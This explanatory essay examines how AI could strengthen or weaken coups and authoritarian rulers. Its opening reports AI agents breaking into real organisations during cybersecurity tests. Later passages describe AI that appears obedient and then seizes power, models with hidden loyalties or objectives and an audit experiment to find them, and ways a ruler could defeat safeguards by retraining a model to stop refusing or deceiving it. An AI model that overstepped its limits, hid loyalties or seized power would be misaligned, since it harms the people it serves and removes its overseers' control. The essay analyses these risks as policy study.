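Several incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can exceed their authority even when their developers run them. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

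All of these break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests, so they are better evidence that agents can ignore limits than that agents would turn against their owner. An agent that ignores limits could still be dangerous for a ruler. If ordered to protect him, it might attack a loyal garrison because it misread a troop movement. Many copies of the same model could also make the same mistake at once, whereas a human plotter has to recruit officers one by one. A junta would probably be less able than OpenAI or Anthropic to notice the problem in time.

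### Could AI make dictators less secure?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Hostile AI agents can cross borders, and the state can't frighten or imprison them. AI can only imitate loyalty to a party or nation. Automation may also leave many citizens without work, and they may blame a government that promised them prosperity.

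The argument about punishment and loyalty is weaker than it looks. Rulers punish people to make them obey, but they can retrain software or switch it off. They also don't need machines to feel loyal, as long as the machines reliably follow orders. Veitch assumes that AI will escape its owners' control, and if he is right, a ruler who depends on it is in danger. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that AI that only appeared obedient could help a coup succeed and then take power for itself.

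People who lose their jobs to AI can't go on strike, but the ruler can't threaten to dismiss them either, so they may have less to lose by protesting. A ruler with enough revenue could pay them to stay quiet, as some oil states do. Otherwise he would have to rely more on police, whether human or machine. Nobody can test these predictions yet, because no regime has replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI.

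### Safeguards and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards mainly for democracies that want to prevent a coup. The table shows how four of these safeguards could fail after a coup.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Who could remove it after a coup |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Use of AI to seize power or attack opponents | Anyone who can change the law or retrain the model |
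| Audits for hidden loyalties | AI that secretly serves its developer or a foreign state | A ruler who bars outside auditors |
| Several independent suppliers | One company or hacker controlling every system | A ruler who gives all the contracts to one company |
| Limits on military AI under one command | One person using machines against his partners | A leader whose partners can no longer stop him |

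An AI system that follows the law might obstruct a coup but obey the new rulers once they change the law. Thailand's junta, for example, gave its leader sweeping legal powers through Article 44. To go on refusing, the AI would have to judge which government was legitimate, as Petrograd's officials did in 1917. Davidson and colleagues admit that it is unclear what AI should do when authorities disagree about the law. Someone could also deceive the AI about what had happened.

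A ruler who has a copy of the model can try to train it to stop refusing. If the model runs only on a foreign company's computers, he needs the company's help to do this. The company could refuse to serve him, but it might also accept his terms to keep a valuable contract.

An audit's success depends on what the auditors can examine. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to its training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model did not. A junta might welcome such an audit of foreign software, because a hidden loyalty could threaten every member. Its leader would have less reason to allow an audit that might reveal to his partners that the system obeyed only him.

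Using several suppliers helps only if their products are independent. Three defence companies could build their systems with the same AI model, and those systems would then share its flaws or hidden loyalties.

Rules can also require safeguards that agencies have not yet carried out. American agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum risk-management requirements for their high-impact AI uses. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required assessments, though they said the work was in progress.

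Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards are worth having even if they can be removed, because some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is less reassuring after a coup, when the leader has already taken a large risk to gain power. His partners are the people most likely to defend shared control, as Chile's commanders defended the unanimity rule that protected them. They need to secure shared control before AI can replace officials and soldiers, because after that the leader no longer needs their consent.
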